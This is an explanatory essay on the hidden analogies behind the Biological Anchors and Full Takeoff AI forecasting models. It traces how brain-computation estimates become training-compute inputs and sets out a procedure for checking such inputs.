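# Hidden analogies in quantitative AI forecasting models

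## What the forecasting models calculate and where analogies enter

Quantitative AI forecasting models estimate when AI will reach some high level of ability and how fast it will improve around that point. Modellers write an equation for AI progress, assign a number or probability distribution to each term, and compute a date. Some of these inputs describe AI itself, such as the price of the chips that run it. Many others describe the human brain, animal evolution, earlier waves of automation, past research, or the growth of past economies. To use one of these, a modeller must assume that AI resembles the other case in the respect that matters. Such inputs are analogies, and readers easily miss them because the finished model shows the number but not the comparison behind it.

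Two models from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, did much to shape the subject. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Biological Anchors, asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning a system with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's work into the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates how quickly AI would pass from useful to fully general. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the foundation, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative one for transformative AI, with some caveats. But Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had worked mostly on the structure of the framework and had not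 yet pinned down many of the input parameters well.

### Units and targets

Both models measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. Scott Alexander's walk-through of Cotra's report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gives the example of a supercomputer capable of 10^17 FLOP/s, which would need about 300,000 years to perform 10^30 FLOP. Because these quantities differ so widely, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. An increase from 10^30 to 10^33 is three OOMs, or a factor of a thousand.

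AI also improves through better algorithms, and the models measure this improvement in the same unit. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a base year, usually 2020. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would count as 10^27 effective FLOP.

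The training requirement is the effective compute that would be enough to train the target system with the base year's algorithms. Davidson openly assumes that such an amount exists, meaning that experts in 2020 could have trained the system with the ideas they already had, given enough computation and two to five years to experiment with it. Under this assumption, new algorithms only reduce the computation needed. If the target system needs an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the framework has no way to represent it.

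Cotra and Davidson forecast somewhat different targets. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, which Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* ties to a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Davidson forecasts AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning a system or collection of systems that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. These tasks include the thinking parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a fault.

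### The arithmetic of Biological Anchors

Cotra compares the training requirement with the largest training run that anyone could pay for in a given year:

effective compute in the largest run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The target comes within reach in the first year in which this product exceeds the requirement.

Astral Codex Ten supplies round values for each factor. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She put the cost of the most expensive training run at $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of national output. Algorithmic efficiency doubled every two to three years; take 2.5. Then in 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020, and the largest run comes to 1.6 × 10^27 effective FLOP.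 Each year spending adds 0.15 OOMs, cheaper hardware 0.12 and better algorithms 0.12, or 0.39 in all. A requirement of 10^33 FLOP lies 5.8 OOMs above the 2025 figure. Dividing 5.8 by 0.39 gives about 15 years, hence 2040. (This is an illustration with round numbers and not one of Cotra's own runs.)

By the same arithmetic, each additional OOM in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years while spending still doubles every two years. The delay rises to about four years once spending reaches its ceiling and grows only as fast as the economy, which Cotra puts at 3% a year. A hundredfold error in the requirement therefore moves the forecast by five to eight years. In Alexander's account, the biological estimates of the requirement range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, a spread of seventeen OOMs, so the choice among them can move the forecast by decades.

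Cotra used a probability distribution for the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI. She built it from six hypotheses that compare training an AI system with the workings of the brain, a human childhood, the genome or the whole of evolution. She weighted each hypothesis by how plausible she found it. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Alexander has since written, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

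The calculation gives only the year in which the computation becomes affordable. Cotra had to decide outside the equation how that year relates to the arrival of the technology. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought the technology was more likely to come from an ecosystem of interacting AI projects than from one enormous training run. She first treated the estimate for a single run as an upper bound on the waiting time, then found reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by using it as a central estimate.

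Other forecasters have kept the equation but changed its inputs. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, also combines investment, hardware price performance and algorithmic progress. It takes the requirement from scaling laws, which are measured relations between the performance of neural networks and the resources used to train them.

### Distance, speed and feedback in the Full Takeoff Model

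Besides a date, Davidson forecasts the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He calls this takeoff speed, though it is a duration, so a small number means a fast takeoff. The percentages weight each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year. To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it and run in enough copies to replace everyone who does it.

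The model begins with a distance. The effective FLOP gap is the factor by which the effective compute needed to train AGI exceeds the amount needed for AI that can perform only 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, and he finds anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible; the evidence from machine learning and biology, he writes, informs the guess only weakly. The speed is the rate at which effective compute in the largest training run grows. It uses Cotra's equation again, and because the three factors multiply, their growth rates (g) add:

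g(effective compute) = g(dollars spent) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

In a toy version of the model, Davidson considers only human investment, without any help from AI. Effective compute first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, partly because developers give the largest training run a rising share of the world's AI chips. That share can't rise forever, so growth later falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. The average is about 0.5 OOMs a year, so crossing 4 OOMs takes 8 years.

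The full model replaces the constant speed with a simulated one. It uses growth economics to convert research spending into better hardware and software, with diminishing returns. It then uses a standard economic model of automation to calculate the effect of AI doing part of the work. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthens the best-guess takeoff from 8 years to about 12, and adding automation shortens it by some seven years, to about 5. The size of that reduction depends on how steeply returns to research diminish and how much a few unautomated tasks slow the rest, both of which economists have mostly studied in other industries.

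Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing the inputs at random from their distributions. The median takeoff was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. His median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he gives for Biological Anchors, although he used Cotra's distribution for the training requirement unchanged. The requirement also limits the gap. If AGI needs only 3 OOMs more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap cannot be 4. This limit lowers the median sampled gap to about 3.3 OOMs and shortens takeoff by about a year, so a figure derived from the brain has some influence on takeoff speed.

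### What makes an input analogical

Philosophers have a standard form for this kind of reasoning, which Paul Bartha sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A source domain resembles a target domain in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. Support for the conclusion can be strong, as when engineers predict stresses in a planned structure from measurements on water in pipes, because the equations match. It can also be very weak, as when Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might support life since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Mary Hesse (1966) called the similarities between two domains horizontal relations and the connections within one domain, especially causal ones, vertical relations. Reid had many horizontal relations but no reason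 to think that spinning on an axis has much to do with being inhabited. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, likewise defines analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. So for the brain to be informative about AI, the relation between how much a system computes and what it can do has to carry over, even if a chip doesn't look like a neuron.

In a forecasting model, an analogical input consists of a source quantity, a bridging assumption and an adjustment. The source quantity is a value observed or estimated in another domain. The bridging assumption is the claim that justifies applying it to AI, and the adjustment is the modeller's correction for known differences. In Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to run a transformative model, the source quantity is about 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. The bridging assumption is that a transformative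 model would need roughly as much computation as the brain to do comparable work. Cotra then adjusts upward by one order of magnitude, to 10^16 FLOP/s, after considering how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 seemed. This adjustment also relies on analogies. According to Astral Codex Ten, it drew on comparisons of evolved with engineered systems, and of AI programs with animals of similar computing capacity, such as a StarCraft-playing program with a honeybee.

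For inputs based on trends measured in AI itself, the main question is whether the trend will continue, though some also involve an analogy. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress began with a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every sixteen months. She slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, on the grounds that progress comes more easily in a well-understood field. She was still applying a measurement from one area of AI to a much harder problem.

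A physical limit does not depend on resemblance to anything else, so no training run can use more chips than exist, whatever brains or past economies were like. A bare judgement has no source quantity to examine. Davidson calls his 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He brackets it between 5%, which might reflect a few one-off successes such as automated driving, and 50%, at which the effects might already be transformative. Cotra's ceiling on spending becomes an analogical input when it is supported by a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.5% of American output at its height. Without that comparison, the ceiling could look like a bare judgement too. With it, one can ask whether AI developers would spend like a government at war.

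### Why the analogies are hard to see

Nothing in a number shows where it came from. FLOP/s is the same unit for a brain as for a chip, so once someone has expressed the brain in it, the figure reads like a hardware specification. Further calculation buries it deeper. Cotra takes her 10^16, shifts it down by 1.5 OOMs to get the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), and puts both into a formula for the training requirement:

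training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. K × P^α is the number of horizons in the training, which grows with the number of parameters P. Because Cotra derives P from F, the brain estimate enters twice, and an error of one order of magnitude in it changes the requirement by 1 + α orders of magnitude. The resulting median is between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon, and looks like a statement about computers even though it depends on the brain estimate.

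Agreement between methods can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten notes that four of Cotra's six hypotheses give dates within twenty years of 2050, and asks whether this agreement is reassuring or suspicious. All the hypotheses except the one that counts evolution's computation use the same estimate of the brain's computation, so those five are far from independent.

Sometimes an analogy justifies leaving a parameter out of a model, so a reader who checks only the list of parameters won't find the analogy. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defines one measure of AI capability by what AI can do and ignores what it costs to run, because he expects AI to be cheaper than a person by the time it can do the work. A footnote supports this with an estimate based on the brain. A rented chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s for a dollar an hour, and a standard estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, "to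 the extent that's a meaningful concept", so one could run a human brain on rented chips for about $10 an hour.

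## Tracing each input to its source

To find the analogies in a model, a reader has to work backwards from the equation to whatever somebody first counted or timed. The procedure below is slow, but most of the work goes into a few inputs.

### The procedure

The first step is to write out the equation, because prose often lumps several parameters together. Davidson's summary, for example, mentions bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do, but only the formula shows that a single number, rho, sets their strength. A simulation has many equations, so it makes sense to begin with those that determine the result. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of that model is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term.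 The biological numbers enter through the level of automation, which depends on the largest training run so far.

The next step is to list every parameter, including those that appear only in a spreadsheet or in the code. The public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, reads its inputs from one spreadsheet and the correlations between them from a separate tab. Other assumptions are in the code itself. Davidson chooses the training requirement for automating 100% of tasks and the gap down to 20%, but the simulation also needs requirements for 5%, 10% and 50%, which the code derives from the same two numbers by a fixed rule. With his best guesses, 5% automation takes about 4 × 10^30 effective FLOP. If a user raises the requirement for full automation and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the rule lowers the requirement for 5%, which few users would expect.

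Correlations and cut-offs are inputs too. Davidson assumes a medium correlation between the training requirement and the gap, because if AGI needs training with long horizons, AI could probably automate 20% of tasks with far less training. The idea of a horizon comes from Cotra, so this correlation brings part of her framework into his. He also discards and redraws any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. He doesn't redraw the training requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the weakness of existing AI.

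The documents may also conflict. Davidson describes sampling each parameter between its "conservative" and "aggressive" values, while Epoch AI's instructions treat those values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside that range. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 and about 3 years. A trace should therefore record which version it follows.

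The next step is to follow each citation back to a measurement and name the domain it came from. An earlier forecast is not a measurement, however often it is cited. Citing authors tend to drop qualifications, so it helps to copy down the original wording.

The next step is to state the bridging assumption in one sentence that could be false. "The brain is informative about AI" is too vague to test. A critic could dispute the more specific claim that a network needs about as much computation as the brain for comparable work. One framework may need several such sentences. According to Epoch AI's visual summary, Biological Anchors also treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which is a separate claim from the one about the brain.

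The last step is to record every adjustment the modeller made by judgement, with its size and direction. An adjustment of one order of magnitude looks small beside a range of seventeen, but several in the same direction add up.

### The counterfactual test

A citation to another domain doesn't prove that the domain influenced the number, because the modeller may have chosen the value first and found a comparison afterwards. The forecast depends on the analogy if the modeller would have chosen a different input had the source quantity been ten times larger. Otherwise, the analogy is only an illustration, and refuting it doesn't affect the forecast.

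Cotra's estimate of how often a transformative network would have to run shows how the test can mislead. She estimates 0.1 to 10 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) per second, on three grounds. Synapses, the connections between neurons, fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds would require 4 to 10 passes a second. If synapses fired ten times as often, her range would hardly move, because the other two grounds already support its upper part. But all three grounds come from human beings, so if people also spoke and reacted ten times faster, the range would presumably shift. It is therefore worth varying all the numbers from a domain together, as well as each one separately.

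Other inputs depend only partly on an analogy. Davidson guesses that world spending on AI chips will double about every three years after "wake-up", his term for the moment when investors recognise AI's economic potential. He cites recent semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build a chip factory, and wartime munitions production. If munitions production had been faster, chip factories would still take as long to build, so his guess probably depends only partly on the wartime comparison. Often it is unclear from the text whether an input depends on an analogy. The input is then best recorded as "undetermined", and it needs testing both with and without the analogy.

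### Signs of a hidden analogy

Values inherited from an earlier model are worth checking first, because the later author usually cites that model and not the evidence behind it. Davidson's figure for the computation needed to run an AGI, 10^16 FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms, equals Cotra's brain-based estimate for a transformative model. The match doesn't prove that Davidson took the figure from Cotra, but it is a reason to check. Inherited values also go out of date. By 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten, but Davidson's 2023 simulations still used her original distribution for the compute requirement.

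Another sign of a hidden analogy is a conversion between unlike units. No law of nature turns synaptic firings into forward passes, or IQ points into FLOP, so the modeler has to assume a conversion rate, and that assumption is usually an analogy.

Inputs described as "conservative" also need checking. Davidson reports that most measurements in particular areas of AI show software efficiency doubling every one to two years. He then follows Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for AGI, and calls this conservative. He combines this rate with a shaky estimate of spending growth to get a return to software research of 1.25, meaning that each doubling of cumulative spending yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. By simple proportion, the measured rates would have given about 1.6 to 3.1. He says that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Whether a value is conservative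 also depends on the forecast, because a small gap in his model makes takeoff faster but delays AGI.

Other inputs are defaults that nobody defends, especially round numbers that match those in an earlier model. Davidson lets spending on the largest training run rise to about 1% of world output, and Cotra had earlier capped it at 1% of national output. Tracing Davidson's ceiling includes checking whether it relies on Cotra's comparison with the Manhattan Project.

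### From the brain to an economic parameter

The training requirement in the Full Takeoff Model is the clearest case of an analogy becoming an ordinary input. It traces back to Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation in a report for Open Philanthropy, where he noted that Cotra's investigation drew on his analysis. In the text now hosted by Coefficient Giving, his best-guess median of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for running one specific type of brain model. He distinguished this from the minimum computation sufficient to do what the brain does, and pointed out that neuroscience has no consensus on these matters.

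After raising the figure to 10^16 FLOP per second, Cotra estimated the number of parameters. She observed that typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. At 0.1 to 10 passes per second, that is 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She chose about 3 × 10^14, below the logarithmic midpoint of 10^15, because she expected developers to keep the number of parameters low so that the model would need less data. Her estimate is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

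The effective horizon adds a third bridging assumption to the two already made, about computation per second and the ratio of computation to parameters. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She allows for long horizons partly because a transformative system may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. The estimate therefore draws on evolution as well as the brain, and the choice of horizon alone moves its median by seven orders of magnitude.

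Another reason Cotra discounts very low compute requirements is that she doubts AI architectures are much more efficient than those natural selection found. In a passage quoted in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, she doubts this partly because it would not fit the evidence from other technologies. After she weighted all the hypotheses, the overall median was 10^35 FLOP.

In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson adds one order of magnitude to the 10^35 because AGI is harder to build than transformative AI, which gives 10^36. For the Monte Carlo simulation, he shifts Cotra's whole distribution by the same amount. He also lowers the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

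In the code, the number is called "full_automation_requirement". It appears beside the growth rate of research spending and the returns to hardware research, and its name doesn't suggest neuroscience. In the model, AI can perform every cognitive task at 10^36 effective FLOP and, with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, 20% of tasks at 10^32.

The requirement passes the counterfactual test. If Carlsmith's median had been 10^16, Cotra's five hypotheses that use the brain estimate would have risen by at least one order of magnitude, and Davidson would have added his own order of magnitude to a higher starting point. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report also describes the requirement as coming mostly from Cotra. An economist who examined only the production functions would not see that this reviewer distrusts the comparison with the brain. The reviewer would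 not be surprised if artificial networks matched the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has synapses.

The number can carry over into later models without a record of where it came from. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users set the requirements for full automation. A user who enters 10^36 because earlier models used it is still relying on the brain estimate behind that number.

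### The inputs of the Full Takeoff Model

The table applies the procedure to the model's main inputs, using the best-guess values in Davidson's summary. "AI trend" includes trends in the chips that AI runs on. Some inputs have more than one kind of source.

| Input | Value | Source domain | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Human brain and evolution, through Cotra | Analogy, plus one OOM of judgement |
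| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs | AI systems of different sizes; brain size in humans and animals; difficulty of partly automating jobs | AI trend, analogy and judgement |
| Substitution between tasks (rho) | −0.5 | Other parts of the economy | Analogy |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending | History of computer chips | AI trend |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending | Particular branches of AI | AI trend carried across branches, slowed by judgement |
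| Wake-up | AI can readily automate 6% of tasks | None | Judgement |
| World spending on AI chips after wake-up | Doubles every 3 years | Semiconductor industry; wartime munitions | AI trend and analogy |
| Hardware research spending after wake-up | Grows 17% a year | Past hardware research; research in other fields; US defence and space research after 1945 | AI trend and analogy |
| Software research labour after wake-up | Grows 25% a year | Recent growth of about 20% in the same field | AI trend and judgement |
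| Largest run's share of the world's AI chips after wake-up | Triples each year up to a cap | None | Judgement |
| Room for that share to grow | 3 to 4 OOMs at the time of writing, 1 to 2 by 2030 | Present use of AI chips | Limit |
| Ceiling on hardware research spending | 1% of world output | None | Judgement |

The mixed entries need the most care. Removing the analogy to wartime munitions still leaves semiconductor revenue as a basis for the growth of chip spending, so that value might still hold. Without the analogies to the brain and evolution, the training requirement has no value until someone supplies another way to estimate it.

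### Progress in one branch of AI applied to another

The return to software research is a borderline case. It resembles a trend because both the measurement and the target lie within AI. But it still requires the bridging assumption that one can infer how fast algorithms for AGI improve from algorithms for image classification and similar tasks.

This is a better kind of analogy than the one with the brain, because researchers can test it before AGI exists. They can measure progress in several branches and check whether the rates agree. They should also compare tasks of different difficulty, since Cotra and Davidson assume progress will be slower on the harder target.

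The reviewer of Davidson's report expects the opposite. Davidson multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argues that the factor grows with the size of the training run. The main evidence is a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol of two neural network architectures, the older LSTM and the transformer. The error of both fell towards the same floor as computation increased, but the transformer's fell faster, with an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167. The ratio of these exponents is 1.18. To match a transformer, an LSTM would therefore need computation that rises as the 1.18th power of the transformer's, once one measures both from the point where their curves cross:

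LSTM FLOP / C₀ = (transformer FLOP / C₀)^1.18

C₀ is the crossing point, about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP. As training runs grow from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the transformer's advantage grows by a further factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or about 150. Three such changes of architecture would raise that factor to several million.

That is a very long extrapolation from a single comparison between two architectures. The reviewer finds some support in measurements showing faster algorithmic progress on harder tasks, but admits that one set of results has no clear trend. This evidence is too weak to justify replacing Davidson's value with a much higher one, but it casts doubt on the direction of his correction. The 2.5-year doubling time therefore belongs in the trace as a judgement rather than a safe lower bound on progress.

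The reviewer raises a different problem, using the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer considers this a qualitative advance that could not be captured by any measure of the computation needed to reach a fixed score. If many future gains are of this kind, even accurate measurements from every existing branch of AI would miss them.

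## Checking inputs taken from the human brain

The training requirement in both models begins with Joe Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. In his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, for which he consulted more than 30 experts, he asked how much computation would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. In a shorter account for Open Philanthropy, he compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

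Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He did not assume that neurons perform anything like a FLOP. His estimate does depend on the computer having enough memory and bandwidth to use all its FLOP/s, and real machines often don't. He warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he happened to consult may lean towards low figures.

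### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to simulate the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, simulating them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Simulating the process that determines whether each of the 10^11 neurons fires takes a similar amount.

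This method assumes that whatever happens inside a cell matters only through the signals the cell sends to others. Carlsmith also assumes that the same compute estimate covers learning. He expects other mechanisms, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add comparatively little compute because most are slower or less precise than ordinary firing, even though they may be important to the brain. If a faithful simulation had to reproduce each neuron with a deep neural network, as one 2020 study might suggest, the total could reach 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons may be so noisy and redundant that nobody needs to simulate them individually. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

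The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

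Carlsmith also applies this method to the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. In his middle case, he guesses that matching human performance would take a hundred times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also guesses that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity does this kind of work, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His other guesses extend the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he calls the inputs "very made-up".

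The limit method uses physics to estimate a ceiling on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary FLOP erase bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 if it multiplied numbers as current chips do. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strict upper bound, because the brain need not perform operations that resemble FLOP.

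Finally, the communication method compares how quickly information moves around brains and computers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the foundation, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than one V100 chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts compared signals across synapses with a benchmark for supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

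The overlap between these ranges only weakly supports 10^15, because a different guess about the visual cortex would change the estimate based on it by orders of magnitude. The 10^15 figure depends mostly on the mechanistic method. Better recordings could reduce uncertainty about the firing rate, but the number of FLOP needed to simulate each signal depends on how much biological detail a simulation can leave out without losing ability. Neuroscientists can't yet determine this, partly because they can't record all of a neuron's inputs at once in a living brain.

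### From a brain to a training run

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra compares training an AI system to bringing up a child. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. She then multiplies by about 1,000:

training FLOP = brain FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × 1,000

The result is 10^27 FLOP. Cotra calls the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, but argues that babies may be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like, and that AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets. She also cites a brief investigation by Christiano, which found that human technologies tend to cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, but use only 1 to 3 OOMs more energy. She suggests that training a model is more like manufacturing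 and running one is more like using energy. Her adjustments, 3 OOMs to the lifetime estimate and 1 OOM to the brain's FLOP/s, are at the low end of those ranges.

Cotra then ruled out requirements so low that some company would already have met them. She gave no probability to values below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and she discounted values up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10^28. The new median is partly a judgement about markets, because the correction relies on what AI companies had and hadn't achieved by 2020.

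For the three neural-network anchors, she uses the formula F × H × K × P^α with the same brain-based F and P each time. Only the effective horizon H differs between them. It runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds for the short horizon, from 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 12 days) for the medium, and from 1 million to 1 billion seconds (32 years) for the long. Within each range, every order of magnitude is equally likely. (Cotra's text puts the lower end of the long horizon at 8.8 hours, but this must be a slip, because it doesn't fit the median of one year or the width of three OOMs that she also states.)

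Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly networks learn. Professional video-game players train for a few years, while AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft. The training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was equivalent to about 3,000 years of reading, yet the model was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Cotra infers that a transformative model would have to acquire a better way of learning during its training. Finding out which of two models learns new skills better might take months or years of experience.

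Developers may be able to avoid such long trials. People can reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about 20 minutes, largely because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

A real task would probably mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q = 0.2 but 15 minutes if q = 0.8, and nothing about the brain determines q.

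For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain-based value of F but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. Her reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller set than all possible brains. With a horizon of 1 to 32 years, the median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and Cotra doubts that researchers could design such a system soon. She finds the genome more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training needs long horizons.

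| Anchor | What Cotra takes from biology | Horizon | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s and length of human development | None | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain FLOP/s | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s, size of the genome, generation times | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain FLOP/s | 1,000 to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
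| Long-horizon neural network | Brain FLOP/s and generation times | 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all ancestral nervous systems | None | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Nothing | None | Higher than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon compute requirement or a smaller one would be enough, though she could see how someone might say one in three. The anchors that use the brain's FLOP/s carry 80% of the total weight, so Carlsmith's estimate of that figure affects most of the distribution.

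### The medium-horizon anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight and includes every kind of bridging assumption in the neural-network anchors. The calculation below uses Cotra's central values and takes K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 from one of her examples.

1. The brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. This assumes that signals between cells account for most of the computation that matters.
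2. Multiplying by 10 gives 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for the model. This assumes that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain for the same work, apart from a tenfold disadvantage for the designs of 2020.
3. Dividing by about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. This assumes that parameters stay in proportion to FLOP/s, as they do when researchers scale up an ordinary network.
4. The amount of training is 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 horizons. This assumes that the relation between network size and data holds far beyond the networks on which researchers measured it, and for a different kind of task.
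5. At 8.8 hours per horizon, or about 32,000 seconds, the model needs 2 × 10^19 subjective seconds of experience. This assumes that hours of experience are enough to tell whether a change to the model helped.
6. Multiplying by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra's stated median is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower than the product of her central values. She combined whole probability distributions, so the two need not be equal, but the gap between them varies. For the short horizon, the product is about 2 × 10^32 and her median is 10^31. For the long horizon, the product is 2 × 10^38 and her median is 10^38. For anyone changing an input by hand, it is therefore safer to multiply her median by the ratio of the new product to the old one than to use the new product directly.

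With α at 0.8, an error of one order of magnitude (OOM) in the brain estimate changes the training requirement by 1.8 OOMs. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four OOMs, so the training requirement spans about seven, which is as large as the difference between the short and long horizons.

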